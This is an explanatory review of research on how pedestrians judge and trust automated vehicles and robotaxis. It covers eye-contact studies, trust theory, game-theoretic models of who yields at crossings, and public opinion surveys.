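# Pedestrian trust in automated vehicles and the problems of sharing the road with them

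## How pedestrians and drivers share the road, and what changes without a driver

Before crossing at a crosswalk without traffic lights, a pedestrian who sees a car coming must judge whether the driver has noticed them, whether the car will stop, and whether to go now or wait for it to pass. Most people decide in a second or two and could not say afterwards how. Researchers who study pedestrian trust in automated vehicles examine how that judgement changes when nobody is driving.

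In an automated vehicle, software does all the driving, at least within a set area or under set conditions. A robotaxi is an automated vehicle that carries paying passengers, usually with nobody in the driver's seat, though a company that is still testing may keep a safety driver aboard to take over if the software makes a mistake. *It's just another car driving*, by Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, describes the driverless ones as operating "without on-board human operators". SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where software can drive wherever a person could. Robotaxis belong to Level 4, where no person has to take over as long as the software stays within its limits.

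A pedestrian's trust in a vehicle is the expectation that it will behave safely toward them when it could hurt them. Calibrated trust matches how the vehicle actually performs. A person who stays on the kerb while a reliable robotaxi waits for them trusts it too little, and mostly loses time. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the vehicle's performance, as when someone steps out too late for any brakes to stop the car in time.

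### What pedestrians go by

Road users learn much about each other from movement. A pedestrian at the kerb draws conclusions when a car slows, stops short of the line or edges forward, and researchers call this implicit communication. Explicit communication means the signals people make to inform others, such as a wave, the horn, an indicator or a flash of the headlights. Eye contact is hard to classify, because a pedestrian may look at a driver to send a message or just to see what the driver is doing.

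In *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, a survey of decades of crossing research, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) report that pedestrians judge a car's distance better than its speed, and that their speed estimates are sound below about 45 km/h. Pedestrians use both judgments to decide whether to cross in the time or distance left before the next vehicle arrives, a decision the literature calls gap acceptance. In one comparison in the survey, the accepted gaps were 2 to 7 seconds for Germans and 2 to 8 seconds for Indians.

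*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports how often people add an explicit signal. On weekdays in November and December 2017, observers stood at six places where people cross without traffic lights: one intersection each in Leeds, Athens and Munich, and a traffic island, a zebra crossing and a jaywalking spot, all in Munich. One observer watched the pedestrian while another watched the driver, and together they coded what they saw from a list of 99 kinds of event. Of 989 observations, 701 were interactions, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same piece of road at about the same time.

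The observers recorded no honking and two flashes of headlights. Drivers gestured in 19 (4%) of the 475 interactions where observers recorded what their hands did, and about 6% of pedestrians gestured. But 89% of pedestrians turned to look at the approaching vehicle. Drivers' responses depended heavily on who had priority. At the zebra crossing, roughly three-quarters of cars slowed for the pedestrian and just over half stopped. No car slowed or stopped for any of the 25 people observed at the jaywalking spot.

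About 140 of the pedestrians at the three intersections also answered questions right after crossing. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and only 27% of all respondents said they had used eye contact to show they meant to cross. These answers are the study's only evidence on eye contact. The team had planned to record it from the pavement but dropped the category after pilot runs because observers could not identify it with certainty. The counts therefore cover horn, light and hand signals, on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Lee and colleagues expect more signalling on slower streets and in deadlocks, where each side is waiting for the other.

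AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested whether pedestrians can see a driver's eyes at all. They photographed one car, a Lincoln MKZ, in nine kinds of light and at six distances from 5 to 30 metres, with the driver looking ahead, looking at the camera or absent. In one online experiment, 180 people said whether they could see a driver; in another, 180 people said whether they could see where the driver was looking. "I can't see" made up 71% of answers in the first experiment and 87% in the second. In the first, it rose from about 60% of answers at 10 metres to 90% at 25 metres. In the second, it was 60% even at 5 metres and reached 91% at 15 metres. When people did say where the driver was looking, they were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

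The participants had expected to do better. Beforehand, two-thirds said that they try to make eye contact with drivers at crosswalks without lights, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do it. After a dozen photographs, the share who believed this fell to 53%. AlAdawy and colleagues suspect that people explain their decisions after the fact, so when they look toward the windscreen and the car slows, they conclude that looking made it slow.

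The paper argues from these distances that drivers' faces can play little part in the decision to cross. A car doing 20 mph covers 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, which is too short a gap for most pedestrians to accept, so they must decide before they can see the driver. This reasoning works for a car that keeps its speed, but less well for the situation the paper sets out to study, in which a car slows down for a pedestrian and may spend several seconds within 10 metres of them. Still photographs of a single model are also a limited substitute for observations on a street. Even so, it is hard to dispute the basic finding that pedestrians can see very little through most windscreens at ordinary approach distances.

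The driver matters more at close range and low speed. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and Madigan (2020) observed 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a British car park. De Winter and Dodou (2022) report in *External human–machine interfaces* that the pedestrian looked at the driver in 65% of these encounters. Drivers who were not looked at were more likely to slow down without stopping, which the researchers interpreted as hesitation, while drivers who were looked at tended either to stop or to carry on. Although pedestrians often look at drivers, research for the UK transport ministry on shared space, meaning streets typically without kerbs or formal crossings, found no instance of people negotiating by eye contact, according to TransportXtra's *Eye contact rarely used to negotiate in shared space*.

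*The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar et al., 2022) reports an online experiment in which people watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. Eye contact from the driver raised the share who felt safe. According to de Winter and Dodou, the effect was strong when the car was slowing or already waiting and absent when it was far off, and eye contact did not make people willing to walk in front of a car that was pulling away.

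Recordings from American roads are consistent with this. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025) studied video of drivers yielding to pedestrians and found that gestures were more common where the right of way was ambiguous than where rules settled it. Drivers waved to sort out who should go, while pedestrians mostly waved to say thank you. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe another US study in which cues passed in both directions in 60% of encounters. That figure includes movement and gaze as well as gestures, so it does not conflict with the European finding that 4% of drivers gestured.

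### Whether a pedestrian's stare stops cars

Road authorities tell pedestrians to look drivers in the eye; Lee and colleagues quote advice to that effect from California, Arizona and Alberta. The best-known evidence for the advice is a field experiment that Nicolas Guéguen, a marketing professor at a French university, published with two colleagues in 2015. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes the method. Four students waited at four crosswalks and either stared at the face of each approaching driver or looked just above the driver's head, until they had data on 2,560 drivers. Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, in *Conditions that influence drivers' yielding behaviour*, give the result as 55.1% of drivers stopping without the stare and 67.7% with it. (*Safe Crossings* has the 55% as drivers who did not stop, but its own breakdown, 65% stopping for women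 and 58% for men, adds up only on the other reading.)

There is reason to be cautious about the gain of nearly 13 percentage points from a look. According to Retraction Watch's *Five studies from "Bust Size and Hitchhiking" author retracted* (2025), a journal withdrew five of Guéguen's older papers in February 2025, citing implausible methods and implausible or wrongly analysed data. The crosswalk study is not one of the five, and his university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. The study's result would still be much more convincing if an independent team had reproduced it.

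Ren, Jiang and Wang (2016), in *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians' eye Contact on Drivers' Comfort Boundary*, ran a similar experiment on 3,000 drivers in Beijing, on a road with a 40 km/h limit. A pedestrian stood at the roadside without crossing and either tried to make eye contact with the driver or looked over the car. Drivers began to slow earlier with eye contact: the share who did so at least 30 metres away rose from 9% to 33% among men and from 50% to 75% among women. Only three drivers stopped with eye contact and seven without. The paper is weak evidence for anything beyond earlier braking, because it contradicts itself on which condition had the longer median time to collision.

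Other experiments found that looking at drivers had no benefit or the opposite effect. Bourquin and colleagues had a man with a white cane wait at two signalled intersections and a roundabout in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and turning his head toward the drivers made no significant difference to how often they yielded. With about 20 trials for each behaviour, the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Guéguen reported. Bourquin and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment by Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi, with 960 observations, in which drivers went more slowly past pedestrians who were busy with a wallet or a newspaper than past pedestrians who watched the car. Perhaps drivers feel that they have to be the ones to avoid a collision when they see that a pedestrian has not noticed the car.

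Staring at the driver may help, but nobody has shown convincingly by how much. Any effect does not depend on the pedestrian seeing the driver, because the driver can see out clearly even when the windscreen shows only reflected sky from the kerb. The windscreen photographs therefore do not refute the staring experiments. AlAdawy and colleagues infer from the photographs that, in most crossings, a pedestrian would not notice that a car had no driver.

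### The social interaction void

Rasouli and Tsotsos raised the opposite worry, that replacing drivers with software creates a "social interaction void", a phrase later work has repeated many times. They describe driving as a social activity as well as steering and braking. People get through unclear situations by signalling to one another and following informal rules that aren't in any statute. One of their examples is a 34-year-old woman who was extremely cautious at yield and stop signs. She had four accidents in four years and was not legally at fault in any of them. In three she was hit from behind, once by a police car. Software that follows the law strictly could be just as hard for others to predict.

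Observations of ordinary traffic suggest that removing the driver would take away little communication with pedestrians. At 50 km/h, drivers and pedestrians rarely communicate explicitly. Pedestrians could lose the nod or wave that a driver gives in a car park, or at a junction where both have slowed and neither is sure who goes first. But a vehicle's movement alone is an imperfect guide to what will happen. De Winter and Dodou cite an analysis of 56 European intersection crashes that involved pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged what would happen, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them too.

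As a remedy, designers have proposed the external human-machine interface (eHMI), a light, display, projection or sound on the outside of an automated vehicle that signals its state or intention to other road users. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (2019), a review of the early experiments, lists what an eHMI might convey: whether the vehicle is driving itself, what it is about to do, whether it has detected the people around it, and how far it can cooperate with them. The simplest version is a marker lamp, often turquoise, which shows only that the vehicle is driving itself. Drive.ai fitted panels that read "Waiting for you to cross", and the Swedish firm Semcon designed a car that smiles when it is about to yield. Drive.ai's message is informative because it describes the vehicle, while an instructive message, such as "walk", tells the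 pedestrian what to do. The review advises against instructive messages because several people may see the same display when they should do different things. Another survey had counted 70 designs by mid-2019, but researchers still dispute whether cars need them.

When that count appeared, anyone who wanted to watch pedestrians meet an apparently driverless car usually had to hide the driver of an ordinary one. In many American cities, they can now watch from a street corner. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US market, had opened its robotaxis to the public in 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, Herger (2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) counted 15 metropolitan areas, with plans for ten countries abroad. Later that month, the company was adding nearly 250 square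 miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so a robotaxi approaching a crosswalk is often empty.

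## Theories of trust and of who gives way

A pedestrian who meets an empty robotaxi at a crosswalk has to judge whether it will stop, usually without knowing much about how it works. Two bodies of theory bear on that judgment. Psychologists who study automation try to explain how people come to trust a machine, and why they may trust it more or less than its abilities warrant. Their theory allows that some pedestrians will hang back from a car that would have stopped for them. Game theorists predict who will go first from what the pedestrian and the vehicle each stand to lose. They expect pedestrians to learn that the car always stops, and then to walk out in front of it.

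### Matching trust to performance

Most of the theory of trust in automation concerns people who operate machines. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes operators who trusted machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when their navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

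Lee and See define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. Other researchers had defined trust as an intention, or as the act of relying on someone. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape how far a person trusts it, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. Behaviour is therefore imperfect evidence of trust, which is a problem for researchers who infer trust from the moment people step off the kerb. A pedestrian who trusts a robotaxi completely may wait anyway because there is no hurry, and one who distrusts it may cross because the bus is about to leave.

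Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two measures of how well trust fits a machine. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If one company's cars fail to detect pedestrians far more often than another's and people trust both about equally, resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. A pedestrian with highly specific trust might step out in front of a robotaxi at noon but let the same car pass in heavy rain after dark.

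Lee and See argue that people can base their trust in a machine on what it has done so far (its performance), how it works (its process) and why somebody built it (its purpose). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A pedestrian can watch robotaxis stop at crosswalks but knows little about the software, and the company built the car to carry its passengers. The pedestrian's trust therefore rests mostly on performance, and if Lee and See are right, one well-publicised crash could shake it badly.

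### Three layers at a crosswalk

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, also called *Trust in automation*, drew on 101 papers from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the reasons trust varies into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned. *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust* (Zhou et al., 2023) describes a model that applies these layers to pedestrians.

Dispositional trust is a person's long-standing tendency to trust automated vehicles in general, which can vary with age, gender and culture. A pedestrian with low dispositional trust would hang back from every driverless car at a crosswalk, on any street. People who tend to trust automation can still monitor it carefully. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

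Situational trust depends on the surroundings and on the person's state of mind, including mood and attention. A wary pedestrian may cross when the signal is in their favour and others have already stepped off the kerb, but wait when alone at an unmarked crossing.

Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. Zhou and colleagues separate the trust people have before they meet an automated vehicle from the trust they build or lose in dealing with one. A visitor who has only read about a robotaxi crash has the first kind, while a resident for whom robotaxis have stopped every morning for a year has both. Someone who first meets a driverless car in an experiment can draw only on disposition, hearsay and a few minutes' learning, so the results may not apply well to that resident.

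To find out what pedestrians' trust consists of, Zhou and colleagues had 36 people in China, aged 21 to 61, encounter a simulated Waymo car in five virtual-reality scenes, then interviewed them about what had affected their trust. Participants agreed most about driving style, with 34 saying that an aggressive style would lower their trust or make them distrust the car. In the aggressive scene, the car approached at 50 km/h, braked hard and stopped 1.5 metres before the crosswalk. In the defensive scene, it approached at 40 km/h, braked half as hard and stopped 4.5 metres before the crosswalk. Brand mattered to 26 people, who took a well-regarded maker as a sign of a reliable car, and 12 mentioned the influence of prior knowledge, such as news of accidents. Six said that the words "safe to cross" on the car would make them trust it too much.

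Zhou and colleagues grouped the answers under eight attributes. Four of them (reliability, competence, predictability and familiarity) were already common in research on automation. The other four are closer to moral judgments: whether the car obeys traffic law, takes care not to hurt people, communicates plainly, and communicates in more than one way. Zhou then tested a questionnaire on 436 pedestrians for a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Investigating pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*. A general propensity to trust helped to predict their initial trust, as did every attribute except communicating in more than one way.

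The interviews are a good guide to what people think matters, but they cannot show whether trust depends on how well the car performs, because the simulated car stopped in every scene. The reports of overtrust need particular care because the researchers asked people to describe effects on their trust in words such as "distrust" and "overtrust". People can hardly know that they trust a car too much without knowing how often it fails.

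### Why a pedestrian is not a user

The people in Lee and See's examples could have switched the machine off or taken over from it. A robotaxi passenger has chosen the ride and can take a bus next time. Pedestrians neither choose nor control the vehicle, and those who distrust robotaxis still meet them at crosswalks. Users also learn from long experience with one system, whereas pedestrians see only the outside of a car for a few seconds. Zhou and colleagues think this is why their participants relied so heavily on brands and news. The researchers also left out loyalty, which an earlier list of attributes for users had included, because designers are more likely to make a car loyal to its passengers than to people on the street.

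Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, define in physical terms when a pedestrian has to trust a car. Within the crash distance, a collision is unavoidable because the car cannot stop in time. This distance is vt + v²/(2μg), where v is the car's speed, t the reaction time of the driver, human or automated, μ the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Beyond a longer escape distance, the pedestrian can get clear even if the car does not slow down. This distance is vs + wv/u, where s is the pedestrian's reaction time, w the car's width and u the walking speed. Between the two distances is what Camara and Fox call the trust zone, where only the car can prevent a collision.

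This example assumes reaction times of one second, a car 2 metres wide, a walking speed of 1.1 metres per second and a friction coefficient of 0.7. The trust zone then runs from about 28 to 39 metres in front of the car at 50 km/h, and from about 8 to 16 metres at 20 km/h. If software reacts in 0.2 seconds instead of one, the crash distance at 50 km/h shrinks to about 17 metres and the trust zone doubles in length. Quicker reactions make the pedestrian safer, but they also lengthen the zone in which the pedestrian's safety depends entirely on what the car does.

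### Crossing as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applies the game to crosswalks, where the pedestrian and the car both want to go first but would rather give way than collide. In a summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he writes that pedestrians today "invariably yield", even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose than the driver and cannot rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. An automated vehicle will not be drunk or distracted and is programmed to obey the law, so pedestrians can cross in front of it "with impunity".

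Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian loses 1 unit by waiting and 1,000 units in a collision. If the pedestrian believes that the car will fail to yield with probability p, stepping out has an expected loss of 1,000p, so crossing is the better choice when p is below 1 in 1,000. A pedestrian who thinks that drivers fail to yield 1 time in 100 faces an expected loss of 10 and waits. If the same pedestrian thinks that an automated vehicle fails 1 time in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.1 and the pedestrian crosses, without having become any braver or ruder.

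Millard-Ball expects large effects on cities. He compares the passenger's ride to travelling down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane. Cars would lose so much time in dense districts that some people would walk or cycle instead. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving the streets over to pedestrians.

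He presents the idea as a thought experiment, and it doesn't fit easily with some observations of ordinary traffic. Most cars slowed for pedestrians at the Munich zebra crossing that Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed. In Beijing, a study cited by Zhou and colleagues found that only 3.5% to 12.9% of drivers yielded at five crosswalks without signals. If the theory is right, automated vehicles should change pedestrians' behaviour much more in Beijing than at the Munich zebra, where pedestrians can already count on most drivers to slow down. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* makes a similar point about Rome, where residents stroll through traffic that tourists dash across. The residents' knowledge of local traffic would lose its value if every car always gave way.

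By Lee and See's definition, a pedestrian who steps out in front of an automated vehicle does not overtrust it if the vehicle yields 9,999 times in 10,000, because that trust is calibrated. But Millard-Ball adds the condition that sight distances and speeds must leave the car room to brake. Someone who steps out 15 metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h is too close for it to stop in time, even with the quicker software, and so trusts the car too much however well it drives.

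### The freezing robot problem

Millard-Ball's game has a single decision, whereas real pedestrians and cars adjust as they approach each other. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, therefore built a game with many turns, later named Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a car approach the same square of a grid at right angles. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). The game penalises each player for delay, but far more heavily for reaching the shared square at the same time as the other. Neither can swerve, wave or flash a light, so each can go only by the other's movement.

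The researchers solve the game backwards. They know the outcome once somebody has passed or the two have collided, so they can work out the best choice one turn earlier, then the turn before that. If the car is y squares from the meeting point and the pedestrian x squares, the value of the position depends on the four positions that could follow:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
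| Car slow | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Car fast | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

When two road users are equally far from the point where they would collide and have equal amounts to lose, the best strategy for each is to yield with a probability that rises as they get closer. That probability never reaches certainty, so even optimal play always leaves a small chance of a collision. When a collision would hurt one side more, as it would a pedestrian, that side yields more often. Camara and Fox observe that this gives drivers in a hurry a reason to buy heavy SUVs, though the advantage may disappear once everyone else has one.

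In this game, once pedestrians have understood that a car always yields, they go first every time, and on a busy street the car never moves. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, a name that Camara and Fox credit to Trautman and Krause (2010). The car in the game gets moving again only if it sometimes doesn't yield, because only then does it pose a credible threat. With the invented numbers above, where a collision is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the pedestrian has a reason to wait only if the car drives on more than once in 1,000 encounters.

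The prediction that pedestrians would bring automated vehicles to a complete standstill has not held up so far. Some people have blocked or teased robotaxis in the street, so pedestrians can learn that the cars will give way, but Waymo's cars are evidently getting through traffic. The theory may still be right about delays at particular corners.

### Penalties milder than a collision

Nobody proposes that cars should hit pedestrians deliberately. Camara and Fox point out that the law might treat a collision that results from a deliberate programming decision as premeditated, and a death as murder. But the mathematics of the game works with any penalty, so a designer can use a milder one more often. If waiting still has a disutility of 1 for the pedestrian, a penalty with a disutility of 5 deters them if the car imposes it in more than one encounter in five. Camara and Fox list jets of water,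 the horn and public shaming on video screens as possible penalties, and mention reports that cities in China have tried similar measures on jaywalkers.

Camara and Fox prefer the car to come uncomfortably close to the pedestrian. The anthropologist Edward Hall proposed in 1966 that people keep others at characteristic distances, with a personal zone from 0.45 to 1.2 metres and a social zone from 1.2 to 3.6 metres. When Camara and Fox set a car in their model to walking pace, the trust zone matched Hall's social zone to within 4%. They suggest that a vehicle could enter this space to make an over-assertive pedestrian uneasy without touching them. For experiments, they built OpenPodcar, a self-driving mobility scooter that reaches 15 km/h.

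This might work for a delivery cart in a pedestrian precinct. On a road it means driving at people and braking late, which is close to the aggressive style that 34 of the 36 interviewees said would damage their trust. A car that intimidates pedestrians to save time also gives them a reason to hang back when it is stopping for them, which causes a new delay. Fox and colleagues suggest other kinds of signalling as a gentler alternative. Their result holds when position is the only signal of intent, so other signals might reduce the risk of collision that the game requires.

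### What the argument assumes

Pedestrians can take advantage of automated vehicles only if they can recognise them. Millard-Ball himself says, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, that while people cannot tell who or what is driving, they may wait to be sure that the car has seen them. In the example above, a pedestrian who cannot tell the cars apart goes by the average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, weighted by how common each sort of car is. Automated vehicles would have to make up about 91% of traffic before stepping out was worth the risk. A robotaxi with sensors on its roof is easy to recognise, so this objection is weaker for today's fleets than it would be for private automated cars that look like any other.

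Pedestrians must also believe that the car will yield. The Register (2016) reports Millard-Ball's view that they either know this or will find out from experience, but learning a small probability from experience takes a long time. A pedestrian would have to see about 3,000 cars in a row give way to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. Few people will keep such a count, so their estimate will come from the maker's reputation, the news and what they see others do, as Zhou and colleagues' model describes. The game shows what a pedestrian should do with a given belief about the car, and the theory of trust is needed to explain where that belief comes from. Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, treats the argument as a case of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they feel safer, so it depends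 on whether pedestrians do feel less vulnerable.

How bad pedestrians consider a collision, compared with waiting, matters just as much, and Camara and Fox's experiments gave very different values for it. When they tracked pairs of volunteers walking toward each other in a laboratory, the volunteers behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about three seconds. Camara and Fox think the volunteers treated the task as a competition. In virtual reality, with a simulated car, people behaved as if no saving of time could make up for being hit. That cannot be literally true of people who cross roads every day, but it suggests that they consider a collision far worse than 1,000 waits. If a collision is as bad as a million waits, a pedestrian will wait even for a car that fails 1 time in 10,000, and the car does not need to be programmed to pose a threat.

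The simple game leaves out law and courtesy, which also keep people on the kerb. Suppose a pedestrian who steps out in front of a moving car also risks a fine or feels bad about holding people up. In the example, the car that fails 1 time in 10,000 gives an expected collision loss of 0.1, so an extra loss of 0.9 is enough to cancel the gain from crossing. Pedestrians may not always feel bad about holding people up. In UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball suggests that automated vehicles "could change norms because of how safe people feel". Courtesy may also depend on who is in the car, since a pedestrian may see little reason to be polite to an empty robotaxi.

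## Surveys of what pedestrians say about automated vehicles

Most opinion polls about automated vehicles ask people whether they would ride in one. The answers are a poor guide to what the same people would do at a crosswalk, though they are often quoted as evidence that the public distrusts the technology. Someone who dreads riding in an automated vehicle may still walk in front of one without hesitating, because a pedestrian, unlike a passenger, can wait for the car to stop before stepping into the road.

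### Polls about riding

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. In January 2025 it interviewed more than 1,000 drivers, and 61% were afraid, down from 66% a year earlier, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The share who would trust such a vehicle to carry them rose from 9% to 13%, and the rest were unsure, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. This is at best a partial recovery, since the share who were afraid had risen from 55% to 68% in a single year in an earlier round, according to Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*.

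*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from AAA's research foundation, uses data from an annual probability-based survey, covering licensed drivers who know at least something about vehicle automation. Over those six years, these drivers grew less comfortable with the idea of riding in a fully automated robotaxi and more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Their most common worry was malfunction. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, nevertheless suggests that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars. Both may be right, since the foundation's data stop in the summer of 2025 and robotaxis have reached many more cities since then.

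Los Angeles has many robotaxis, but few residents ride in them. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service and that most doubted the services were safe. Most residents who know robotaxis must therefore know them from the outside, as pedestrians do. In Texas, which also has robotaxis, a poll described in Ardary's *Poll* (2026) found that people supported self-driving vehicles in principle but also wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

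The largest international comparison is *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, by Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026). National research teams asked about 42,000 adults in 29 countries how comfortable they would be "being transported in a driverless car", on a scale from 0 to 10. 57% answered between 0 and 3, which Bautista and colleagues counted as uncomfortable. People in Japan and South Korea were more at ease than most, Americans less so, and Filipinos were the most concerned. But most of the variation was between people in the same country. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in the three attitudes the report covers, which also include worry about jobs and comfort with robotic surgery. The teams also ran their surveys at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, so some of the differences between countries may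 reflect changes in opinion over time.

Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that their greatest fear is job losses. That is a good reason to dislike driverless cars, but it has no bearing on whether one will stop at a zebra crossing. Most Londoners are also uncomfortable, but YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that, on the whole, they expect the technology to match human drivers on safety eventually. Discomfort is evidently different from an expectation of danger, and a poll about comfort does not separate the two.

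In the early American polls, women and older people were more often afraid to ride in self-driving cars. An AAA survey covered by Automotive Fleet found this fear among 81% of women and 67% of men, and among 82% of baby boomers and 69% of younger drivers. Hardly anyone had seen such a car at the time, and the figures concern passengers, so they don't show that women or older people would wait longer at the kerb.

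Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* reports that in a 2017 AAA survey, three-quarters of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and only 10% said they would feel safer sharing the roads with driverless vehicles. The other 90% include everyone who expected no difference, not just those who would feel less safe. AAA surveyed drivers, who would encounter the vehicles from their own cars rather than on foot.

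### Walking and cycling beside Pittsburgh's test cars

The best early record of what pedestrians and cyclists thought comes from Pittsburgh, where Uber began testing automated vehicles in September 2016 with staff in the driver's seat. Early the next year, the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH) asked people how they felt about sharing the streets with these vehicles. BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) draws on 1,119 responses. The group first emailed its 2,900 donor-members, 321 of whom replied, and then received another 798 responses from the public after promoting the survey through its website, social media and news coverage. BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) describes a repeat survey of 795 people two years later. By then 61% of respondents had encountered an automated vehicle while walking, up from 46%, and 53% while cycling, up from 35%.

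In both rounds, respondents felt safer around automated vehicles than around human drivers. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Bike Pittsburgh survey* (2019) reports that 61.4% felt safe or very safe on the road with self-driving vehicles in 2019, while 17.2% felt that way about human drivers. In 2017 the figures were just under 60% and about 30%. The gap grew from about 30 points to 44, almost entirely because opinions of human drivers worsened. BikePGH suspects that the comparison reflects frustration with motorists. Someone who rides to work among speeding drivers may welcome a car that keeps to the speed limit even if they don't much trust its software.

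The sample is far from representative of Pittsburgh. Respondents chose to take part, and nearly half of those in 2019 were members of a cycling organisation. Members were friendlier to the technology in 2017, when about 10% of them disapproved of Pittsburgh as a proving ground, compared with 16 to 20% of other respondents. The survey is good evidence that many people who walk and cycle can feel at ease near these cars, but a poor basis for estimating how many do.

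It is harder to tell whether exposure makes people more trusting. In *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019) analysed the BikePGH data and found that people who had dealt with an automated vehicle on the street expected significantly greater safety benefits than people who had not. This held for both pedestrians and cyclists. They conclude that more contact will improve attitudes, and recommend that lawmakers allow more testing on public roads.

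The data do not quite support that conclusion, because nobody surveyed the same people before and after they encountered an automated vehicle. Enthusiasts may have looked out for the test vehicles or recognised them more quickly. In BikePGH's breakdown for 2017, disapproval was no lower among members who had experience with the vehicles than among those who had none, and only about four points lower among the public. Between the two survey rounds, the share of respondents who had encountered an automated vehicle rose by 15 points or more, while the share who felt safe near one rose by less than two.

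Between the survey rounds, in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. When BikePGH asked whether this had changed people's opinion about sharing the road with automated vehicles, about 60% said it had not, 37% said their opinion had worsened, and nearly 3% said it had improved. Many of the written comments blamed Uber's testing practices and its handling of the death rather than the technology. In Lee and See's terms, these respondents lost trust in the people behind the machine more than in the machine's performance. Their trust therefore held up better than one would expect of trust based on watching cars go by. However, they were unusually well informed, with 73% claiming to follow news about automated vehicles to a moderate or large extent.

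### Reasons for distrust, and whether people can recognise the cars

BikePGH invited people to describe their encounters, and their comments are more informative than the percentages. One respondent who could tell whether a human driver had seen them asked, "how do i know if AI sees me?" Another wrote that the car "obeys a logic that is by definition not human". Their unease is real even if, as the windscreen photographs of AlAdawy and colleagues suggest, pedestrians overestimate how well they can read a human driver.

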